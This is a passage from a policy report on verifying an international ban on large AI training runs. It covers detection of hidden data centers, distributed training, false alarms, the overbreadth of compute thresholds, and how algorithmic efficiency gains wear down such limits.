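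The best public evidence on how large a data center must be to be recognized in satellite images comes from a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 for this purpose. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are a small sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The program's limit could be anywhere in that range, so it might recognize a site of 5,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single open study. The study shows that detection is possible at that size, but it doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable. More effort might find them, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects.

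In another respect the 10-megawatt figure may be too optimistic, because recognizing a known data center in a picture is easier than finding an unknown one in a country. A program that misses nothing may also flag many lawful buildings. FAS suggests using satellite images as one verification method among several.

Epoch AI's search has a similar weakness. Its researchers learn of sites from news, rumors and existing databases, then check them against permits and satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Epoch estimates a site's power by counting its cooling fans, but the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. The smallest cluster that a search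 from scratch could detect may therefore be closer to 100,000 H100-equivalents than to 10,000.

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment allows larger sites to stay hidden, but few researchers have studied how much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out. Inspectors would have to find such a site before training started, because it could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than a day.

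The amount of computing that can go undetected will also grow as chips improve. Cooling equipment reveals how much power a site uses, but newer chips do more computing with the same power, so a 10-megawatt building will hold more computing in a few years than it does today.

### Electricity and sales records

Data centers run day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power after closing time, so power companies could search their records for customers with a high, steady load. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is probably an undercount. A government could check every site on a list of that length.

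Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency miners also use power steadily. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also have steady demand at the 1-megawatt scale. At 100 kilowatts, a hidden site would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

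Electricity records are most useful in combination with images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power. But inspectors need the power companies to cooperate, and a government that is hiding a site can tell the companies not to. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

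The alternative is to trace where each chip went. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because the supply chain is narrow, and because chips are closer than buildings to the activity a treaty would control. Epoch's public data show how much outsiders can trace. They link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but only 15 percent to a known site. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

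Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large would require one offender to own all the missing chips and put them in one place, which is unlikely. But even 1 percent of them would make a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Even if a sales record lists the buyer, inspectors would have to visit, count the chips and compare the total with the number the company bought. They could do this fairly quickly for a few dozen large owners, but checking the 3.36 million chips with smaller or unknown owners would take much longer.

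### What inspectors could use now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each a largely separate way to check compliance. The first is security features built into the chips. The second and third are devices that inspectors attach from outside, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and deals only with the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it doesn't cover the smallest clusters.

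The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs "implementation-ready", but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect offenders to be able to get around the chip features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

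Scher and Thiergart are equally cautious about technology, writing that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first. One exception might be a secure processor that sits beside a chip and monitors it. They think engineers could probably design and test one in under two years and then add it to existing chips. On-site inspection could begin almost at once if governments allowed it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, inspectors would count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras.

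Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches and argues that research now would make later agreements easier by reducing costs and security concerns. Harack expects much more difficulty with mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles. Data centers don't move, but their owners would still worry about what an inspector might learn inside.

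Most of the technology under development would help control known chips, but a monitoring device can't help inspectors find a chip it was never attached to.

| Method | When it could be ready | Use in finding hidden sites |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Almost at once, if governments grant access | Confirms or clears a suspected site |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Now | Can reveal a site of any size, if someone talks |
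| National intelligence | Now | Can reveal a site, but other countries may be unable to check the evidence |
| Satellite images | Now | Useful from about 10 MW for recognizing a site, probably higher for searching |
| Chips that report their location | After better protection against tampering | Only for chips that have the feature |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Under two years for one design, longer for most | None until inspectors have found the chip |

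Whistleblowers are probably the best hope for finding sites too small to see from above, but smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that someone has reported the site reaches 50 percent after about 50 days if 500 people know, about 17 months if 50 know, and nearly seven years if 10 know.

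The 1 percent figure is invented, and real insiders don't act independently. An offender would choose loyal staff, and people who fear punishment may all stay silent. But one unhappy employee could report the site in its first week. The calculation still suggests that a 180-day search could rely on insiders at a large project but not at a small one.

### Training spread over many small sites

An offender might also avoid building a large site by using distributed training, in which many sites train one model together. Each site works on a different part of the data and sends the others its proposed changes to the model's weights. Epoch AI's search for the world's largest data centers, which it defines as groups of buildings usually less than 10 kilometers apart, would not pick up such a network.

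MIRI's proposed treaty prohibits splitting a large cluster among small sites, because it counts chips networked to do one job as a single cluster, wherever they are. But this rule is hard to enforce. If each site stays below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an inspector who finds one sees nothing obviously illegal, and the owner can deny that the site is part of anything larger. MIRI also set a limit on the speed of connections between sites, hoping that slower ones would make joint training impractical.

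MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a researcher there later tested that assumption by reviewing the published experiments and building a simulator to predict how well much larger networks would train. The results led MIRI to add a second treaty limit, on memory. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, would now have to register, even if its computing power is below the cap.

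MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites. The offender would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI argues that the offender could never be sure that no technician would report the network. It also expects governments to have located a very large share of existing chips when the treaty began, leaving few for such a project. Inspectors could visit sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence at one site might lead them to the others. MIRI concludes that these methods together make the operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

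This is a good argument about frontier-scale training, since it would be hard to keep so many technicians quiet. It is weaker for smaller models, because an offender training at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites and people. The simulator also extrapolates to networks larger than anyone has tried, and MIRI was testing its own proposal. MIRI expects few chips to be left over, but that depends on governments having found almost all of them at the start, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest of the three tasks.

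### How long could a secret project last?

Researchers have published more estimates of how many chips could stay hidden than of how long they could stay hidden. MIRI gives one of the few time estimates. It expects that governments would find large data centers within days or weeks, but that estimate doesn't apply to small sites. In Gan's model, deterring cheating requires a 32 percent chance of discovery within a year, but he doesn't claim that inspectors could achieve it.

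The most detailed attempt at an answer comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In July 2026 it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the group estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large sites. It also estimates that a government that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage over its rivals. In this report's terms, that decade is the harm time, which limits how long inspectors could search but doesn't show how long they would need.

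Both numbers depend on favorable assumptions. The plan is a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions, though other countries still cheat when it benefits them. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centers, with monitoring technology that is still being developed. The post's writer, who had recently recommended grants to organizations developing that technology, expects it to be ready in one to two years.

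The 98.5 percent looks high beside the other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten's million missing chips are about 5 percent of the total, more than three times the share the AI Futures Project expects to stay hidden. Epoch's median estimate of chips smuggled into China is about 4 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in January 2026. If China joined a treaty, its government could declare many of the smuggled chips, so not all of them would count as hidden. But inspectors would have to trust its count or rely on estimates with a fivefold range.

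The estimate of more than a decade depends on what counts as harm. In the AI Futures Project's plan, legal AI keeps improving inside monitored data centers, so a secret project has to overtake rivals that have far more chips. Under MIRI's treaty, legal development would mostly stop, and the same hidden chips would probably give a violator an advantage much sooner. In January 2026, 1.5 percent of the world's computing power was about 225,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven weeks if they were in one place. If a dangerous model needs only that much computing, a 180-day search is far too slow.

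## What harmless activity would an early ban stop?

A tighter cap on chips slows a hidden project down and gives inspectors longer to find it, but it also brings more harmless work under the rule. A rule can be too broad. A ban on training above a set number of FLOP, for example, would stop a university from training a very large weather model, though the model could hurt nobody. Inspectors can also mistake a lawful site for a breach, such as a cryptocurrency mine for a hidden data center. Better drafting can make a rule less broad, but even a perfectly drafted rule will produce false alarms if the inspectors' methods are imprecise.

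### Why the dangerous share shrinks upstream

One way to measure a ban's overbreadth is by the share of the banned activity that could lead to the feared harm. That share shrinks as the ban moves to earlier steps, back toward chip manufacturing, because each step supplies several later ones, most of them harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of the largest training runs could produce a dangerous model. Suppose also that these runs make up a tenth of all training, that training makes up a fifth of the work in large clusters, and that large clusters hold half of the world's AI chips. Then the dangerous runs would make up 10 percent of the activity stopped by a ban on the largest runs, 1 percent for a ban on all training, 0.2 percent for a ban on large clusters, and 0.1 percent for a ban on AI chips.

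The actual shares of computing used for research, training and inference are hard to establish, because the same data centers handle all three. 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may leave Epoch "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use".

Even so, by a rough estimate, the largest runs need only a small share of the chip stock. At the speed assumed earlier, the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 could do about 4.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 0.2 percent of that, and ten such runs about 2 percent. Developers also run many experiments before a final run, which could multiply these shares several times, but most of the stock would still be used for other things.

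| Banned step | Harmless activity inside the ban | How the proposals narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Chips for customer service, hospitals, universities | MIRI would mostly track new chips instead of stopping production |
| Holding chips | Running existing models, academic experiments | Owners may use their chips at monitored sites |
| Building data centers | Everything that AI chips do | None of the four proposals bans it |
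| Large training runs | Large models for science, medicine or driving | Higher limits, licenses, exemptions |
| Post-training | Adapting an old model to a new language or trade | MIRI allows it up to 10²³ FLOP; *A Narrow Path* would license it |
| Research | Methods that make models cheaper for everyone | MIRI would restrict only work that advances toward superintelligence or undermines inspections |

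If a rule lets harmless activity continue under supervision, it matters less that only a small share of the activity it covers is dangerous. MIRI's cap on unmonitored chips works this way, but the supervision is heavy. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that need monitoring. Governments would try not to house AI chips alongside other kinds of computer, which would be awkward for research machines that combine the two. Anyone moving AI chips would have to get approval and give 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Countries outside the agreement could not own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

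### How many models each limit would catch

In mid-2025, MIRI counted 50 to 100 models above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Higher limits covered far fewer at first. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) found one model on sale in the EU in July 2024 whose developer had officially reported more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders estimated that a few more, including GPT-4, were also above that limit. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

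These numbers rise every year if the limit stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more models crossing each line every year than the year before. The forecast assumes that nobody bans such models, so it gives a rough idea of how many a ban would prevent.

Who a ban would affect depends on how much a run at its limit costs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. At the same rate, a run at MIRI's limit would cost less than $1 million, which a university consortium or a medium-sized company could afford. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $700 million, so a ban at that level would affect only a handful of very large developers.

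The ban would also favor established developers, because those with existing models above MIRI's limit could keep selling them while newcomers could not train rivals. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives a related warning that rules based on computing power give influence to the few companies that control it, including influence over which risks regulators take seriously.

Limits much lower than MIRI's would restrict ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with what typical academic and business projects use, and concluded that limits low enough to block misuse of small models would significantly disrupt legitimate work. The computing for a single academic experiment would be enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. For harms of this kind, no limit on computing would stop the dangerous uses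 without also stopping harmless ones. A limit can work better against dangers that only very large models pose, if such dangers exist.

### What the lost activity is worth

MIRI's researchers concede that their proposed agreement would give up beneficial AI abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse some of their new powers, though MIRI thinks the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. The researchers also call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They don't quantify these drawbacks, and a halt might last for decades.

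Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt. The chips that existed in January 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts, so at that rate they represent an investment of at least $300 billion. Under MIRI's treaty, their owners would lose only part of this, because they could still earn money from existing models. The value of medicines or services that better models might have produced is harder to estimate and could be much larger.

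Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how much danger the ban removes. A ban is worthwhile if

r × H > B

where r is the cut in the yearly probability of catastrophe, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and B the benefit lost each year. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing a year's benefits, the ban must cut the yearly probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. MIRI's researchers, who think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, would expect a ban to clear this bar easily. Someone who puts the yearly chance at one in a million would reject it unless they thought H was vastly larger. Because r counts only the danger that the ban removes, a ban that most offenders could evade would have to justify the same losses with a smaller gain.

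### Speed limits and possession offences

Laws often forbid a harmless act because it is easier to recognize than the harmful one. A speed limit is meant to prevent crashes, but it also applies to a careful driver on an empty road. Police can measure speed quickly, and drivers know in advance what the rule requires. Many countries also punish people for possessing an unlicensed gun, whatever they planned to do with it, because someone might be shot before there was proof of a plan.

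Arms control has used numerical limits in the same way. MIRI cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argues that a number avoids the disputes over meaning that a vaguer rule would cause.

People usually accept such rules if the harm is serious, judging each case would take too long, and innocent people lose little or can get permission. A speed limit delays a careful driver by a few minutes, and a hunter can apply for a gun license. A training ban meets the first two conditions if MIRI is right about the danger. It fits the third less well, since a company that cannot train a model may lose its main product.

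It also matters whether the accused can show that the act was harmless. The EU's AI Act gives developers this chance when a model exceeds its threshold. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments "shall" assume that unauthorized development above the limits aims at superintelligence. The clause provides no way to rebut this assumption, although the treaty has a process for settling disputes. As written, the clause would treat a researcher who exceeded the limit through a counting mistake the same as a government secretly trying to build a superintelligence.

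The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that, even without a ban, courts and regulators might use training compute to judge how risky a system is under existing law.

### Is computing a fair stand-in for danger?

MIRI would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so it uses computing power as "an available proxy". Researchers disagree about how good a proxy it is.

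Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, say that more computing in training reduces a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to bring greater abilities, and that greater abilities tend to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, so they call computing "a very crude proxy for risk". As an invented example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and each step depended linearly on only the one before it, the correlation between computing and risk would be only about 0.5.

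Heim and Koessler still consider computing power the best first filter. A regulator can estimate it before a training run begins, a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires a platform to assess its risks to society if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler think a model that exceeds the threshold should be examined more closely, and that the results should decide which safeguards the developer needs.

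Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that thresholds as governments were using them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP instead of another number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data that a model has memorized, get worse as models grow, but they already appear in models far below either threshold. Size is also a poor guide to ability. Hooker notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

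That comparison is weaker evidence against FLOP limits than it seems, because parameters measure a model's size, not the computing used to train it. A small model trained on a lot of data can take more FLOP than a large one trained on little. Hooker's point about better data and methods is stronger, since these do let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. But they agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, and that agreement matters more for a ban than the dispute does. They think crude proxies should trigger cheaper, less final requirements, with stricter ones only above higher thresholds. A ban is the strictest requirement, and MIRI would apply it at the lowest limit of the four proposals. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described even regulation between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP as "a very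 cautious approach", and the one most likely to cover harmless models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also states that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

Heim and Koessler do allow two exceptions. Governments may require precautions based on the amount of computing alone if developers can drop those precautions once they prove unnecessary. Governments may also go further where a high threshold affects only a few rich companies. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP might fit the second exception for now.

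MIRI answers that testing may come too late. Heim and Koessler's approach relies partly on testing a model once it exists, and by then someone may have stolen it or it may already be dangerous. If harm could quickly follow training, a filter that only leads to further tests leaves no time to act on a warning. People who expect danger to appear gradually, in models that developers can test and withdraw, have much less reason to accept a ban based on such a crude measure.

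The use of compute thresholds was still disputed in late 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" among three camps, which favor well-designed thresholds, reject them, or would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) belongs in the third camp. It recognizes that compute can be measured, predicted before training and checked by outsiders. But it advises against using compute alone, partly because different kinds of model need vastly different amounts and because the amount doesn't show how people will use the model.

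*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules that only make developers register large models from rules that stop them from releasing models. Registration is a small burden, so a poor proxy for risk does little damage. Rules that stop releases need a careful weighing of benefits and harms, though computing and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. By 2026, doubts about using computing as a proxy had grown. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the computing used in initial training as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, and discusses thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending instead. Those thresholds would work for deciding whom to audit but would be of little use in a ban, since a secret state project has no revenue to report.

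### Making the rule narrower

The most common remedy for an overly broad ban, used in three of the four proposals, is to require permission for runs somewhat below the banned size. MIRI set its lower threshold at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Reaching it would take 16 H100s about a week.

Requiring permission also burdens developers. In MIRI's paper, a training run between the two thresholds needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may refuse. (The version on the book's website is milder and has a 30-day deadline.) Developers may use only methods on an approved list. A French company training a modest model would have to show its code and data to officials from the two countries where its main competitors are based. Supervised access and logs would limit leaks, but the company would probably still worry about them.

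MIRI's exemptions, such as those for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, would work only if inspectors could check what a training run was for. An inspector could recognize the sensor recordings used to train a driving system, but "medical" text might also be used to train a general model.

Governments have also tried separate limits for particular fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP, and on other models above 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler doubted that such a limit suits specialized biology tools, which need about 100 times less computing than general models. A limit low enough to cover these tools would cover a large number of developers, and data quality matters more than computing to what the tools can do.

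Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures of risk into an index. This suits a regulator who wants to examine the most advanced models of the day, but it doesn't suit a ban, because the threshold would rise with the models and never stop progress toward a dangerous one.

### What happens when inspectors suspect the wrong site

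False alarms can be common even with a method that looks accurate. Suppose inspectors have a list of 1,000 candidate sites, one of which is violating the ban. Their method flags a violating site 90 percent of the time and a lawful site 5 percent of the time. It will flag about 50 of the 999 lawful sites, so the chance that a flagged site is violating the ban is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50), or just under 2 percent.

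A second and third check help a lot if their errors are independent. The table assumes that each check has the same accuracy and that inspectors pursue only sites that fail all of them.

| Candidate sites | Checks | Lawful sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the breach | Chance of missing the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1 | 85% | 27% |
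| 20,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 10% |

The last row shows the effect of looking for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts (roughly 100 H100-equivalents). That estimate doesn't include other buildings that use power in the same way.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent checks, but one harmless site can fail both. A cryptocurrency mine may well do so, because it can draw up to 500 megawatts, needs heavy cooling and runs day and night. Telephone exchanges and university campuses cause similar confusion in the power records. A visit can settle most of these cases, because the machines that mine Bitcoin do only one kind of calculation and can't train a model. Inspectors could then keep a list of cleared sites and return occasionally to check that nobody had swapped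 the equipment.

Monitoring data centers would also produce false alarms. The program that looks for hidden training in a site's power draw has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, so it would flag a lawful site about three times a day. If inspectors responded only to ten or more flags in a day, and the errors were independent, fewer than one lawful site in 1,000 would reach that number on a given day. The real share would probably be higher, because a lawful job that resembles training can run for hours and cause a cluster of false alarms.

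Repeated false alarms would weaken a treaty first by delaying inspections. If inspectors can clear one flagged site a day, a real breach among 50 false alarms will wait about 25 days on average. That would use up nearly all of the 28-day margin calculated earlier for an offender that buys 10,000 chips after the treaty begins and can do harm at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Fruitless inspections would also strain relations, because each one exposes a lawful owner's secrets and gives a government that dislikes inspections a reason to call them spying. Negotiators faced this problem before the 1963 test ban. Distant instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a year to allow. MIRI's draft requires its executive council, at first the United States and China, to approve surprise inspections, apparently by consensus. Consensus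 would protect members from harassment, but it would also let either government block an inspection of its own site.

Inspectors might also stop taking alarms seriously, or demand more proof before acting, and so miss real breaches. A stricter method would have the same drawback. If it flagged only 0.5 percent of lawful sites but caught 60 percent of breaches, a flagged site would have about an 11 percent chance of being in breach, but the method would miss four breaches in ten.

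False alarms matter most if the response is automatic. Inspectors could save about two weeks by cutting a site's power without waiting for governments, but if they did so at the first flag in the example, they would shut down about 50 lawful sites to stop one breach. A treaty could instead have them visit a site after a flag and cut its power only once a breach is confirmed, which would shorten the warning by about two days.

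## How fast do better algorithms wear a computing limit down?

A training limit caps how many FLOP a developer may use, but not how good the resulting model is. When researchers find better methods or better data, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can match one that used to take 10²⁵, so a ban that once kept that ability out of reach no longer does. As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to search for smaller sites every year, which would raise more false alarms.

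### How researchers measure the gain

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers pick a level of ability, usually a score on a set of tests, and compare how much computing developers needed to reach it in different years. If matching a score took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10²⁴ now, efficiency has improved threefold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, points out that this method counts gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms. Ho thinks data may explain much of the gain, because developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models.

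Researchers have all the information this calculation needs for only a few models. Developers often keep their computing totals secret, and models master most tests within a year or two, so nobody can follow one score for long. Some researchers draw a line through the models that used the least computing at each level of ability and measure its slope. Others fit a statistical model that relates ability, computing and date, and their estimate is only as reliable as the relationship they assumed.

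### Estimates from 2.5 to 60 times a year

The most quoted figure comes from a 2024 statistical study by Ho and several co-authors. They found that the computing language models needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Ho now calls that assumption "clearly false". According to an essay by Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study.

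Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem of short-lived tests by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. They then split each model's ability into two parts:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

In this equation, k is how much a model gains from more computing, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models from all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from computing alone, a developer would have to multiply its computing by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The computing needed for a fixed ability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

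That answer depends heavily on k, which the researchers estimated from only twelve models. A low k means extra computing helps little, so the method credits more of the improvement to algorithms. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a 4-fold gain from algorithms each year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold gain, and the range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a different result, and they trust it less than the others.

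The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's treaty paper. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten tests. At each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The computing needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

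The individual lines in Scher's analysis ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line started with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same performance level with what looks like far less computing. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week; xAI had probably just used a lot of computing. One critic argued that the wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models also score better because their developers train them for the tests. When Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

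Taking other studies into account, Scher's best guess is a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. The critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one level of ability. The two disagreed less about the likely pace than about the method, though the critic thought that test scores would exaggerate the real gain.

Estimates from 2026 are lower than Scher's. Ho's essay gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold, but the main one of these measures the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score, which a training limit does not control. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (late 2025) gets about 3.5-fold. It uses the length of the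 tasks that models can complete and includes post-training, but it relies on only two model families to judge how much computing helps.

| What the estimate covers | Year published | Fall in computing per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Leading models on a combined scale of 38 tests | 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Catching up with a known ability, 2023–2025 | 2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (average) | 2–200×, around a best guess of 20× |
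| All training, including post-training | 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| Mainly the computing needed to run a model | 2026 | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the computing needed for an ability falls once some model has it. Followers can move quickly because they know the ability is possible and can train their models on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities and took 3 percent of the computing.

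A ban is meant to stop anyone from building the first dangerous model, and an offender cannot distill a model that does not exist. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the computing needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't help a run of that size go beyond them. Rates of 16 or 60 times a year therefore probably overstate how fast better algorithms would weaken a ban adopted before anyone trained a dangerous model. They fit better if a developer has already trained one that others can distill.

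### How many years a limit lasts

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes two ways better algorithms defeat a computing limit. Dangerous training can come to need less computing than the limit allows, so a monitored data center could do it legally. It can also come to need so little that it fits on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor.

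In the first case, the time until a limit fails is

years = ln(FLOP needed today ÷ limit) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

If a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the ban is set at 10²⁴, developers have to become 100 times as efficient to reach it within the limit. If efficiency triples every year, that takes ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

In the second case, for example, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days needs about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large. Once better algorithms cut the computing needed to a tenth, 10,000 chips can do the run in the same time, and a site of that size is roughly the smallest that analysts can recognize from above. The last column of the table covers a limit on chips that governments lower to keep pace with better algorithms, starting from MIRI's cap of 16 H100-equivalents.

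| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP slips under a ban at 10²⁴ | Years until a 116-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 10,000 chips, not 100,000 | Years until a cap of 16 chips has to fall to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The disagreement between the estimates matters less than it first appears, because the times differ by less than a factor of four even though the fastest rate in the table is 20 times the slowest. Even at the slowest rate, a ban set 100 times below the danger level would last about four years, or one American presidential term.

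The warning margin would run out sooner than the third column suggests. The earlier estimates allowed 194 days to find and stop a hidden cluster. A cluster of 10,000 chips can finish the dangerous run within that time once the run needs only about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the margin reaches zero after about 20 months if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, or 12 months if they improve 6-fold.

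An offender could also gain by waiting. With 10,000 hidden chips, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP started today would take about 38 months. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, an offender who waits 14 months can finish the equivalent run in 11 more months, or 25 in total. The chips can stay switched off during the wait, so inspectors would detect no heat or electricity use from them.

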